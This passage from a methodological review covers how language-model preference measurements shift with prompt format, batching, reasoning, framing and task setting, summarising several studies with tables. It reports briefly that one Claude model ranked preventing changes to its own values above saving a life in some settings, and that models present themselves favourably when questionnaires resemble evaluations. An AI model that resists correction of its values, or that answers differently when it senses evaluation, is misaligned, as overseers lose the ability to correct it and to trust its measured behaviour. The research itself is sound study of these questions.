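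| Model | Pair against item: failures (of 48) | Reversals | Direct against two steps: failures (of 96) | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 6 | 66 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 4 | 51 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 1 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 5 | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

For each combination of item type and person description, Ford and colleagues also fitted the set of dollar values that best matched all the answers. Five models failed this wider test in all nine combinations, and Qwen failed it in four. The typical remaining error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19–45% for hotels. Some hotel offers were odd because the design combined ratings from half a star to five stars with prices from $100 to $1,000.

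The number of failures is a poor measure of a model's inconsistency, because noisy answers make disagreements harder to detect. For apartments, the average remaining error was $65 for Qwen and $38 for Claude Opus 4.8, yet Claude failed all three of the wider tests and Qwen failed none. Ford and colleagues therefore also report the size of the disagreements. Most of the disagreements in the table left the preferred offer unchanged, so they matter more to a study of exchange rates than to one that only needs to know which offer the model prefers.

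Splitting a comparison into more steps made the answers less consistent. In a supplementary test on four changes of a single feature, such as travel time, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps was larger with 16 steps than with two for every model. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap grew from 8% to 36% of the price. Small errors in the same direction add up, so a researcher cannot safely estimate a large exchange rate by adding up many small comparisons.

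Ford and colleagues compared two ways of asking for a number but did not include plain choices. People can express opposite preferences when choosing and when pricing. Participants in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) mostly chose the safer of two lotteries but on average put a higher price on the riskier one, and the same reversal occurred with earlier and later payments. Inconsistent prices are therefore not unique to language models. Ford and colleagues also had no people answer the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models were less consistent than the people they were standing in for.

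### Free text against a fixed reply

One small experiment on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared free-text replies with a fixed format. The models chose which of two tasks they wanted to do, but never had to carry them out. The pairs came from a list of twelve tasks, which ranged from designing a deep-sea creature to planning sabotage of nuclear power plants and included "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". In one version, the models could write up to 1,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1 nano identified their choice, if they had made one. In the other, a structured format forced them to select an option.

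A Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into ratings, with "Do nothing" set to zero. Each task fell on the same side of zero for both models and both formats, but the size of the ratings differed, sometimes by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, so there were few comparisons to show which of these they disliked more. The forced format provided those comparisons, but it treated a choice between two rejected tasks like any other choice.

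The difference in size may not reflect a change in preferences. A format that makes a model more decisive would stretch all its ratings, as a lower temperature does, without changing what it prefers. Comparing the ratios of ratings would separate this stretching from a change in preferences. Free text also gives a model room to reason, so the absence of a forced reply may not be the only cause of the difference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* tested preference questions that the given information does not settle, and found a significant difference between free text and multiple choice in about half of the comparisons. The effect varied strongly with the task.

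### What each format is suited to measure

Forced choice is suited to ranking options, even ones a model barely distinguishes, because every valid answer contributes to the ranking. It requires presenting each pair of options in both orders and recording how often the choice changes. It cannot show whether the model would express the preference without being made to choose.

To find preferences that a model expresses without being forced to choose, the researcher needs to include neutral options and vary their position so that they don't always come last. The two formats work well in sequence. The researcher first asks with the neutral options, then repeats only the pairs that received neutral answers as forced choices. This shows which preferences appear even when a neutral answer is available and which appear only when it is not. If the answer depends only on the position of the options,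 the data don't support a ranking of that pair.

Free text is better for finding out whether a model accepts the question, because refusals and qualifications remain visible. Researchers should check a sample of replies by hand, since the model that classifies them can mistake a hedged answer for a choice.

When there are many items, asking the model to price each one takes fewer questions than comparing every pair. Twenty items need 20 price questions, compared with 190 pairwise questions, and the prices show how far apart the items are as well as their order. But all the prices should come from the same kind of question, and a small difference between two prices is weak evidence about which item the model would choose. To find out whether a model would take $3,000 or a car, it is safer to offer it that choice than to ask what the car is worth.

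## Experiments comparing few long prompts with many short ones

A researcher comparing all 190 pairs of 20 outcomes can send each question in its own call or save money by putting dozens in one prompt. This is often described as a choice between short and long prompts, which is ambiguous because a prompt can also be long when each question describes its scenario in detail, and an exchange can be long when the model has to write an argument instead of answering with a single letter. A prompt with 40 one-line questions may contain as many tokens as one with a single 40-line dilemma, but the two can distort the answers in different ways.

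### How one answer affects the next

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to present a questionnaire. *Single-item presentation* asks each question in a new context. *Sequential presentation* asks the questions one after another in the same conversation. *Battery presentation* puts all the questions in one prompt, and the model answers them in one reply.

With single-item presentation, no answer can affect another. In a conversation or a battery, the model's context includes its earlier answers, so an early answer can pull later ones towards it, an effect called *anchoring*. In a battery, the model also reads all the questions before answering any, so even its first answer may differ from the one it would give to that question alone.

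The World Values Survey study provides evidence that models anchor on their own earlier answers. Libovický ran the whole questionnaire as one conversation and calculated how strongly the answers to different questions correlated across runs. The questions were the same each time, so the conversations differed only in what the model had already written. Any correlation beyond chance must come from those earlier answers, and separate calls would have produced none. In six of the eight combinations of model and prompt, the correlations were stronger overall than among people. A model that happened to give a conservative answer early on would, for example, tend to give more later.

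Putting more questions in a prompt can also shift the average answer. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), GPT-4 answered items from a personality questionnaire, with between one and 20 items per prompt. As the number of items grew, its scores moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait. The shift was about as large when all the items were worded in the same direction, averaging 0.76 points, or 1.15 times the standard deviation among people. Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2 showed the same bias, and it was stronger in larger and more recent models. *The Personality Trap* (2026) attributes such shifts to models treating the questionnaire as an evaluation and presenting themselves favourably. The purpose of a questionnaire is easier to infer from 20 items than from one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the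 effect may have changed. A preference study has the same weakness if a long list of moral trade-offs looks more like a test than a single trade-off does.

The order of the questions also affects the answers. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes a media survey that Gemini answered as 1,144 simulated people, with the whole questionnaire in one call. Randomising the order of the items reduced the average error from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Every bias kept its direction, but some individual items shifted by as much as the average error. Simulated use of short-form video was very low in the fixed order, perhaps partly because the item came right after questions about streaming services and YouTube. The study also includes three runs in the fixed order, which provide a baseline for how much answers vary without reordering.

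A researcher can test for such effects by asking two related questions in both orders. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) does this with pairs such as support for affirmative action for racial minorities and for women. It also replaces the American politicians in one survey item with Tony Blair and Gordon Brown. A model's training data may describe the order effect that people show on the original item, but is less likely to describe one for the substitute. The researcher has to repeat the test for each new model, because *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that the influence of earlier answers can differ between models, between releases of a model and between system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). An intervention inside the models weakened this influence, but in some of them it also changed the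 answers to questions asked alone, so it is not a ready-made correction.

### Accuracy and cost when models simulate people

Anchoring does not necessarily make answers less accurate when the aim is to predict what people say. Kreutner and colleagues had ten open-weight models answer as each of 7,530 respondents to a US election survey. The models rated from 0 to 100 how warmly that person felt towards various groups, in 16 questions. With three presentations and three random seeds, this produced 10.8 million answers. The results for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, were:

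| Presentation | Calls per person | Input tokens per person | Time for the full run | Average error per answer | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item | 16 | 4,288 | 3 h 22 min | 17.87 | 14.73 |
| Sequential | 16 | 8,216 | 9 h 29 min | 18.23 | 14.18 |
| Battery | 1 | 723 | 1 h 35 min | 17.67 | 13.56 |

The last column compares the spread of simulated and real answers within groups defined by gender, race and ideology; lower values are better. Answers from the battery were about 8% closer to the real distributions than answers from single items, and the battery used a sixth as many input tokens. Sequential presentation used the most tokens because each call resends the whole conversation.

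The battery also matched the distributions better than single items in all but two of the ten models, the small Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. Errors on individual answers differed much less between presentations. The battery may produce better distributions because a rating of 60 means little until the model has rated other groups on the same scale. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the battery as the default when the description of the person is long, provided researchers test it on their own model and task.

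Stability across repeats doesn't show which presentation to use, because the battery and single items each give repeatable results that disagree with each other. For Llama 3.3 70B, the distance between distributions varied by about 0.01 across seeds, while the two presentations differed by 1.17.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and three smaller open-weight models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, based on the users' posts. One version put the whole questionnaire in a single prompt, and the other sent each item in a separate call. All calls used temperature 0, and repeated runs were nearly identical. Neither version was consistently better, because the one with the smaller error varied by trait and model.

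Adding the posts made the most difference in the single-prompt version. With all the items in one prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's average error for agreeableness fell from 1.33 points without the posts to 0.68 with them, on a scale from 1 to 5. With separate calls, GPT-4's error for the same trait fell from 0.69 to 0.60. Part of Llama's gain comes from its poor starting point, since random draws from the population's scores had an error of only 0.75. A default answer close to most users' scores can also produce a low average error. With separate calls, GPT-4's error for openness was 0.50 overall but about 1.1 among the least open quarter of users. Di Cursi and colleagues report no token counts, but a typical user's posts totaled about 870 words, so the separate calls would send about 52,000 words of posts per user.

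The most favourable results for multi-question prompts come from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, who predicted people's answers to four large social surveys. Each prompt contained a profile of the respondent and, for reference, some of the respondent's real answers to other questions. They grouped related questions into batches and put those that seemed easiest first. Compared with one question per prompt, batching raised accuracy in 46 of 48 combinations of survey, model and number of reference answers. For example, with one reference answer per question, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the World Values Survey rose from 49.1% to 53.0%. Batching also cut prompt tokens by 58% on average and made the predictions 3.3 to 14 times faster. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy peaked at around 8 to 16 questions per batch and then levelled off or fell slightly.

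Batching alone does not explain these gains. A question asked by itself came with one to three reference answers, while a batch pooled the reference answers of all its questions, so each question in a batch of eight could draw on up to eight times as many of the respondent's real answers. Giving a single question the same pool would show how much of the gain comes from answering questions together. The choice of questions for each batch also mattered, since accuracy fell more when Li and colleagues grouped them at random than when they removed any other part of the method.

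These results all concern simulated people and may not carry over to a model's own preferences. People's answers to related questions are correlated, so a model that has correctly predicted how important religion is to someone can use that answer to predict the person's view of same-sex marriage. There is no survey data to check a model's own preferences against. If the model's second answer depends on its first, the researcher gets partly the same information twice, and the model looks more coherent than it would in separate calls. A preference study should therefore avoid putting related questions in the same prompt, even though Li and colleagues found that doing so improves predictions of people's answers.

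### Forty questions ten times, or 400 single calls

Suppose a researcher has 40 forced-choice questions and wants ten answers to each. She can put all 40 in one prompt and run it ten times, or ask one question per prompt and make 400 calls.

The difference in cost depends on how much text the questions share. If the shared text takes c tokens, each question takes q, and a prompt contains C questions, the input per question is

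c/C + q.

The token counts for Llama 3.3 70B imply about 240 shared tokens, mostly describing the person, and 30 per question. With those lengths, 400 single calls would use 108,000 input tokens, while ten batteries of 40 questions would use 14,400. Questions about a model's own preferences don't need a description of a person. With 20 tokens of instructions and 60 per question, the totals are 32,000 and 24,200, so the batteries save only about a quarter. If the model also writes 200 tokens of reasoning per answer, both designs add 80,000 output tokens, which usually cost more than input tokens. The batteries then save little overall, unless the model writes less reasoning per answer when given 40 questions at once.

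For any one question, both designs give ten independent answers, because the ten batteries are separate calls. The designs differ when the researcher combines questions, for example to estimate how often the model picks the safer of two options across all 40. If the answers within a battery have an average correlation of ρ, and all the questions are about equally noisy, the variance of the overall average is

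s²/400 × (1 + 39ρ),

where s² is the variance of a single answer. With single calls, ρ is zero. With ρ = 0.1, the bracket is 4.9, and the 400 battery answers are worth about as much as 82 independent ones. At even odds, the standard error rises from 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. A researcher who treats the 400 battery answers as independent will report an interval less than half as wide as it should be. Calculating an average for each battery and using the spread of the ten averages avoids this mistake. A positive correlation is an advantage when comparing two questions, because an error that both answers share cancels out of the difference.

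Repeating a long prompt more times would not remove the systematic effect of the context. In a fixed order, question 25 always follows the same 24 questions. Shuffling the questions for each run averages over the possible orders, but every prompt still contains the other 39 questions. The runs therefore estimate how the model answers each question when it is asked alongside the others, which may be what the researcher wants if people will use the model in long conversations. Asking each question in a separate call estimates the answer to that question on its own.

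With single calls, the researcher can also vary the wording of each question independently, which makes better use of the ten answers than repeating one wording ten times. A badly formatted reply affects only one answer, while in a battery it can make all 40 unusable or match them to the wrong questions. But the researcher cannot use separate calls with fixed prompts to measure how one answer affects another, which requires a conversation or a battery.

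In *Tampering with Large Language Models*, a practical guide for public administration researchers, Overton, Robison and Sheneman (2025) prefer one question per call unless cost is a concern. Their warning about anchoring relies on an earlier study by Stureborg and colleagues. They accept prompts with several questions if the researcher checks the effect of order and shows that the same questions asked singly give similar answers. Ten answers per question in each design are too few for this comparison. If a model's answers split about evenly between two options, the share of either answer would have to differ by about 44 percentage points between the designs to be statistically significant. With 100 answers in each design, a difference of 14 points is enough. The researcher could therefore make 100 single calls for each of a few questions and compare them with 100 runs of the combined prompt.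 If the results agree, the combined prompt is safe for those questions and that model. If they don't, it is measuring something different from the single questions.

### A score alone or reasoning first

Even when a prompt contains a single question, researchers can ask for a short or a long answer. Libovický compared an instruction to give only a number with one to write a step-by-step justification before the number. The models gave their own answers, without playing a particular person. The table gives the mean squared difference between these answers and the averages among American respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

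| Model | Sampled, score only | Sampled, reasoning first | Greedy, score only | Greedy, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.073 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.059 | 0.125 | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.082 | 0.199 |

With sampling, reasoning brought three of the models closer to Americans and moved EuroLLM further away. Under greedy decoding, the effect was reversed for Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen. As in the earlier car and money example, greedy decoding may have produced answers that the models seldom give when sampled.

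In a preference study, a smaller distance from Americans does not mean that a measurement is more accurate. Asking for reasons can substantially change the measured preference. With sampling, EuroLLM's score changed by 0.066, more than the distance between any two of the Western countries. Libovický also found that estimates stabilized after fewer runs when the models reasoned first, so using more tokens per answer may reduce the number of repeats needed.

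The experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning about one question, because all 143 questions were asked in the same conversation. When a model reasoned, its justifications stayed in the context and could affect all its later answers. Correlations between answers to different questions were stronger with reasoning in three of the four models and weaker in Qwen. Repeating the comparison with one question per call would separate the effect of reasoning on an answer from its effect on later answers.

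### Values inferred from choices and from long arguments

Many uses of language models require paragraphs rather than letters. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether the two reveal the same values. They used five families of small models, with at most 9 billion parameters, before and after *alignment* (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The comparison worked as follows:

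1. In the short form, a model chose one of two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether Emma should disclose her health status. Each action was linked to several of 301 values, including honesty and privacy. A rating algorithm designed for team games, TrueSkill, raised the scores of the values behind the chosen action and lowered those behind the other.
2. In the long form, the model wrote exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the dilemma, and the prompt told it to put the arguments for its most important values first.
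3. GPT-4o split the text into arguments and assigned values to each. A value scored higher the earlier it first appeared, averaged over all the responses in which it appeared at all.

The two sets of scores correlated weakly. Alignment improved the agreement somewhat, but it remained low. Values inferred from five arguments agreed less with those inferred from 10 or 20 than the values from 10 and 20 did with each other, particularly on the everyday dilemmas. On 63 questions about public issues such as crime and automation, agreement between the different lengths was generally lower, and alignment did not reliably improve it.

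Noise in either measure lowers the correlation between them, so a weak correlation does not by itself show that longer answers express different values. Nair and Wang therefore sampled ten long responses to each question at temperature 0.9 and compared the rankings of values between samples. OLMo 7B's rankings agreed poorly between samples, which may explain why its long answers had little relation to its choices. Answers of different lengths can be expected to agree at most about as well as samples of the same length do.

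The scoring method may also create part of the effect of length. Suppose a model orders its arguments for each dilemma the same way however many are requested, so that asking for five instead of 20 only cuts off the last 15. Fairness always first appears in the third argument. Loyalty first appears in the second argument in half of the dilemmas and in the fifteenth in the rest. With 20 arguments, fairness has an average position of 3/20, or 0.15, and loyalty has (0.10 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.43, so fairness ranks higher. With five arguments, fairness has a position of 3/5, or 0.60. Loyalty is missing from half of the responses, which the average ignores, so its position is 2/5, or 0.40. Loyalty now ranks higher, although the model's priorities haven't changed. Counting a missing value as last would avoid this reversal.

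The two forms differ in the kind of preference they measure as well as in length. With the short form, researchers infer values from choices that do not mention them, which makes these revealed preferences. With the long form, they ask the model to arrange its arguments by its values, so the preferences are partly stated. To test length alone, a researcher could ask for the same choice with a letter, one argument or ten arguments, and score only the choice. Nair and Wang's results are still a good reason not to assume that values measured with one-letter answers will carry over to essays, at least in small models.

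### Detail in the question

The effect of a question's length is hard to study because extra detail usually adds information. Adding a long commute to a choice between $3,000 and a car, for example, makes the car more useful, so a change in the answer may be reasonable. A test of length has to keep the options and their payoffs the same. It could compare the bare question with a version that restates the same facts at greater length and another that adds irrelevant facts, such as the weather on the day of the choice. If only the version with irrelevant facts changes the answer, the cause is probably the content of those facts rather than the number of words.

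The personality study is a much less direct test, because each additional post adds information about the person. Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 growing portions of the six longest sets of posts. The error fell for some traits, stayed flat for others and rose for others still. On the longest text, the smaller models' errors fluctuated more than GPT-4's, and Gemma 7B began to return invalid answers beyond about 3,500 words. More relevant detail about a person didn't reliably improve predictions. This is a reason to keep preference questions short, but the study didn't test longer descriptions that leave the choice unchanged.

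## Experiments that change the wording or setting of a choice

Two prompts can have the same options, payoffs and answer format but describe the choice differently. The best-known experiment with this kind of change was on people. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same programmes, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die, and the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option.

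With 600 people at risk, 200 saved and 400 dead are the same outcome. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal in people's choices by a change in starting point. When the options are described as lives saved, people start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains. When they are described as deaths, people start from zero deaths and count the dead as losses. If each additional life saved or lost counts for less than the one before, saving 200 people is worth more than a third as much as saving 600, which favours the certain option. Likewise, 400 deaths are more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble.

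### When two wordings ask the same question

A *framing effect* is a change in the answer when the description of a choice changes but the options and payoffs stay the same. A researcher who claims one has to show that the payoffs are the same, which is harder than it seems.

The two descriptions of a choice must each imply the other. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, discusses David Mandel's objection that the two disease problems may fail this test. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The certain option then saves 200 or more in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second, so readers can reasonably like it better in the first. Mandel's remedy is to write "exactly 200". A prompt can also state both how many people are saved and how many die, and vary only the order.

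Two logically equivalent wordings may still give the reader different information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore also require that the reader can't infer anything relevant from the writer's choice of wording. Suppose a seller says that a car failed to start on 5 of the last 100 mornings, rather than that it started on 95. The record is the same, but a buyer may reasonably take the first version as a warning. A language model trained on human writing could draw the same inference.

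Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, argue that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the decision maker would, on reflection, regard them as the same problem. They cite a study of lung cancer treatments in which 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when they read survival rates and 44% did when they read the matching death rates. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients. But McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, report that people often see nothing unreasonable in answering two frames differently, and that arguments on either side hardly change their minds. A person or model that answers differently in two frames is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. The difference still matters for measuring preferences, because a result from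 one frame doesn't predict the answer in the other.

### One vote, described in two ways

Wang and Zhang (2026) report the broadest test on language models in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They described a vote between options A and B in two ways and asked each model how it would vote if it were a living person. In the *individual wording*, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than 50% of people choose B. In the *collective wording*, those who chose B die if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. Choosing A is always safe, so the only reason to choose B is to protect others who might choose it.

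Each of 82 models from 11 families received each wording 20 times, at temperature 0.1. Overall, B made up 4.3% of answers to the individual wording and 68.8% of answers to the collective one.

| Family | Models | B, individual wording | B, collective wording | Calls without a valid answer (individual, collective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% | 1 and 0 of 60 |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% | None |
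| Doubao | 4 | 0% | 84% | None |
| Kimi | 3 | 0% | 80% | 9 and 11 of 60 |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% | 70 and 80 of 280 |
| Qwen | 15 | 5% | 71% | None |
| Grok | 3 | 3% | 68% | None |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% | 6 and 31 of 360 |
| GLM | 8 | 4% | 46% | 1 and 34 of 160 |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% | 11 and 10 of 80 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% | None |

The percentages count refusals and other invalid replies as answers other than B, so they understate some shifts. Every valid answer from the Claude models was A with the individual wording and B with the collective wording, but the table shows only 71% for B with the collective wording. Across all models, the share of valid answers that were B rose from 4.5% to 76.5%.

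Combining the results for a family also hides differences between its models. DeepSeek's 25% could mean that all three models sometimes chose B, or that one chose it in 15 of its 20 calls and the others never did. Wang and Zhang found no significant effect for DeepSeek and call it the least sensitive family, but in their test they treated the 60 calls per wording as independent, although the calls come from only three models. The overall figures mostly reflect GPT, Qwen and Claude, which account for 47 of the 82 models.

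The largest difference hidden by the overall figures is between replies with and without visible reasoning. With the collective wording, B made up 69% of replies overall, but 81% of those without visible reasoning and 25% of those with it. Invalid replies can't account for this gap, because even if all 166 came from the group with reasoning, B would be at most 47% of that group's valid answers. The models in the two groups may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that reasoning weakens the effect. Running the same models with reasoning switched on and off would test whether it does.

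The low temperature probably enlarged the shift, as it does whenever a change of framing reverses which option a model is most likely to choose. The experiment shows that wording changed which option most models favoured, but it provides much less evidence about how strongly they favoured it.

It is also doubtful that the two wordings are equivalent. Wang and Zhang say that they are, but each leaves some outcomes unstated:

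| Your vote and the result | Individual wording | Collective wording |
|---|---|---|
| A, and most people choose A | You survive | Unstated |
| A, and most people choose B | You survive | You survive |
| B, and most people choose A | You die | You die |
| B, and most people choose B | Unstated | You survive |
| B, and the vote is exactly even | Unstated | Unstated |

The payoffs in the two versions match if the reader assumes that people survive unless the text says otherwise. But each version omits facts in a way that favours the observed result. The individual wording includes the safety of those who choose A but not the possibility that B succeeds, while the collective wording includes everyone's survival if B wins but not the safety of A. The shift may therefore come from missing facts as well as from emphasis. Stating every outcome in both versions, and changing only the order and emphasis,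 would separate the two. Wang and Zhang also suggest that isolation from other agents amplifies the effect, but they ran no condition in which agents could communicate.

### From a general principle to a particular case

Other experiments deliberately add detail to the choice. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) first asked models about a general principle, such as whether employees' pay should depend on how much they contribute. They asked each of 23 such questions in its original form and in ten paraphrases. GPT-4.1 answered yes to 10 of the 11 versions of the pay question, so its stated support for the principle was 0.91.

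They then wrote 124 concrete cases with two options each, one of which follows the principle. Within a set of cases, they changed one factor at a time, such as the number of people at risk, the role of the decision maker or what other people had chosen. The deviation is the absolute difference between stated support and the share of cases in which the model followed the principle. If a model supports a principle in 9 of 11 general questions and follows it in 5 of 10 cases, the deviation is |0.50 − 0.82| = 0.32.

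The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, though the questions asked for one of two answers. The two models with similar averages differed more by topic. On questions of reciprocity (returning good or bad treatment), the deviation was 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.288 for Gemini. On a mixed group of questions that included cooperation and environmental ethics, it was 0.321 for GPT-4.1 and 0.632 for Gemini.

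A deviation of 0.371 does not mean that 37% of choices broke a stated principle. A model that supports a principle in half of the general questions and follows it in half of the cases has a deviation of zero. Chance also produces deviations, since there are on average only between five and six cases per principle. Answering every question by coin toss would typically produce a deviation of about 0.2.

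The harder question is which departures are inconsistent. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It had a car swerve to save five pedestrians at the cost of one other person, but not at the cost of two. A strict utilitarian would swerve in both cases. But the general question concerned one life against five, and someone can accept that trade while rejecting one that costs twice as much. Whether a departure is inconsistent depends on what the added detail changes:

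| Change to the case | What it does to the options | Would a different choice be inconsistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Swerving hits two people instead of one | Doubles the cost | No |
| Swerving has a 50% chance of hitting two people, not a certainty | Halves the expected cost | No |
| A note says that most players took a gamble whose odds the prompt already gives | Nothing | Yes, unless the model has a reason to conform |
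| "Peter" choosing between two women becomes "Kate" choosing between two men, with the same looks and incomes | Changes only the people's sex | It depends on the question |
| "100 individuals are saved" becomes "200 individuals die" | Nothing, if 300 people are infected | Yes, but the prompt never states the total |

In the dating case, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when answering as Peter and the one with the higher income when answering as Kate. This switch is inconsistent if the task is to apply one standard to everyone, but sex is relevant evidence if the task is to predict what a typical man or woman would do. The prompt, "Who do you like?", doesn't specify which task is meant. When Gu and colleagues asked for a justification of Kate's choice, GPT-4.1 cited compatibility and financial stability but did not mention sex, so its explanation would not have revealed what caused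 the change.

The average deviation combines all of these cases. It shows that stated principles are a poor guide to particular choices, but it doesn't measure how often a model is inconsistent. To measure that, a researcher would have to decide before collecting the answers which changes leave the reasons for the choice intact, and count only the deviations that follow those changes.

### Fifty phrasings of a preference question

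In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between options they had almost no reason to prefer: two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. A language model wrote 50 phrasings of the question, starting from "Which of these two names do you prefer?" Each model compared 200 pairs of each kind of item, in both orders and under every phrasing, giving 20,000 answers per kind at temperature 1.

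Averaged over the phrasings, all five models shared several preferences. They chose the larger number in 70 to 79% of comparisons, the name more popular among babies born in 2020 in 65 to 75%, and the name more popular in 1960 in only 34 to 42%. Three models chose prime numbers significantly more often than other numbers, and four chose names beginning with a vowel significantly more often than other names. The title refers to a modest preference for names with soft sounds, as in "bouba", which was significant in three models. Among the cities, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured names from mythology and avoided names from chess under nearly every phrasing.

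The phrasing still accounted for between 1% and 20% of the variance in the answers, depending on the model and the kind of item. Its effect was larger than sampling noise could explain in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and kind of item, and both exceptions involved Gemini 3 Flash.

When asked which of two items it "would put first", the model overwhelmingly picked the name that came first alphabetically or the smaller number. These are sensible answers to a question about order, but they reverse the usual preference for larger numbers. For each phrasing, Blumer and colleagues arranged the numbers in the order that contradicted the fewest answers. In an earlier set of comparisons, 0.2% of answers to the "put first" phrasing contradicted that order, compared with a third of answers to "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" Consistency is therefore a bad way to choose a phrasing,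 since a researcher who kept only the most consistent one would have measured how the model sorted the numbers rather than which it preferred.

Other differences have no obvious cause. "Please identify your preferred option among these two" was also sometimes an outlier, although it seems to mean exactly the same thing as the original question. Questions phrased as commands tended to favour the first option listed. Blumer and colleagues had a language model sort the phrasings into such categories, so these patterns are better treated as ideas for new experiments than as established effects.

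With no payoff at stake, the models seem to fall back on features that stand out, such as size, primeness and recent popularity. Other features can mask their preference for round numbers. In the main comparisons, the models chose multiples of 10 only 37 to 52% of the time. When Blumer and colleagues built pairs that differed in this feature and matched as closely as possible in the others, the models chose multiples of 10 81 to 85% of the time. A multiple of 10 is never prime and its last digit adds nothing to the sum of its digits, so in ordinary pairs it often lacks other features that the models favour.

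A preference can therefore hold across 50 phrasings and still be weak evidence of what a model values, because it may only be a stable way of breaking ties. This matters whenever an experiment offers an answer that stands out by itself, such as an equal split of money. A useful check is to test whether the model still picks that answer when doing so leads to a slightly worse outcome. For example, a researcher could run this test on a model that prefers the number 700 to 300.

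### The task around the choice

Trhlik and colleagues tested how a model chooses when the same choice comes up during other work, which rephrasing the question does not show. They added one line before the question to announce the task, such as writing a Reddit post, and another after the options to tell the model to reason within that task. The model could then write up to 768 tokens before choosing. In the neutral setting, it received only the question. A version of the experiments without the reasoning gave qualitatively similar results.

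To measure exchange rates, they compared all pairs of 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions, sums of money and events that affect the AI itself. Each pair appeared ten times in each order and setting. They fitted a Thurstonian model separately for each setting, with "no change" fixed at a value of zero. The exchange rate between two outcomes is the ratio of their values. This gives five ratios, one for each setting, and the shift is the largest divided by the smallest. If one outcome is worth twice as much as another in a news article and three times as much in a vlog script, and the other settings fall in between, the shift is 1.5.

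The reported median of 2.47 is an average over five models, whose medians ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It compares the two most extreme of five settings, so it overstates the difference between two typical settings, which was a factor of about 1.55. Sampling error also raises the figure, since the largest ratio can never be smaller than the smallest. When an outcome's value is close to zero, a tiny change in it can greatly change the ratio, which may help explain why one pair in 20 shifted by a factor of more than 38. Such cases affect the median much less than they would affect the mean.

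The broad order of outcomes changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, and receiving money stayed above debt. The changes were among closely ranked outcomes, and 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Some of these changes affect conclusions about safety. In the school essay, for six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to its own values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other three settings.

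In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues compared the effects of changing the setting, paraphrasing the question and changing the temperature when models judged 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, a change of setting significantly altered the choices in 37% of tests, a paraphrase in 10% and a change of temperature in 5%, which is the rate chance alone would produce in tests at the 5% level. Compared with their averages, all five models leaned more towards Global South countries in the vlog script and more towards Global North countries in the neutral setting.

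The task carries information, so these shifts are not framing effects in the strict sense. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects a Reddit user to say, and Trhlik and colleagues do not separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. The distinction hardly matters for predicting what the model will write in a Reddit post, but it is decisive for a claim about the model's values. A study could test for it by asking the model, within the same task but in separate calls, which option suits the post and which option the model itself prefers.

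### How to write, check and report wordings

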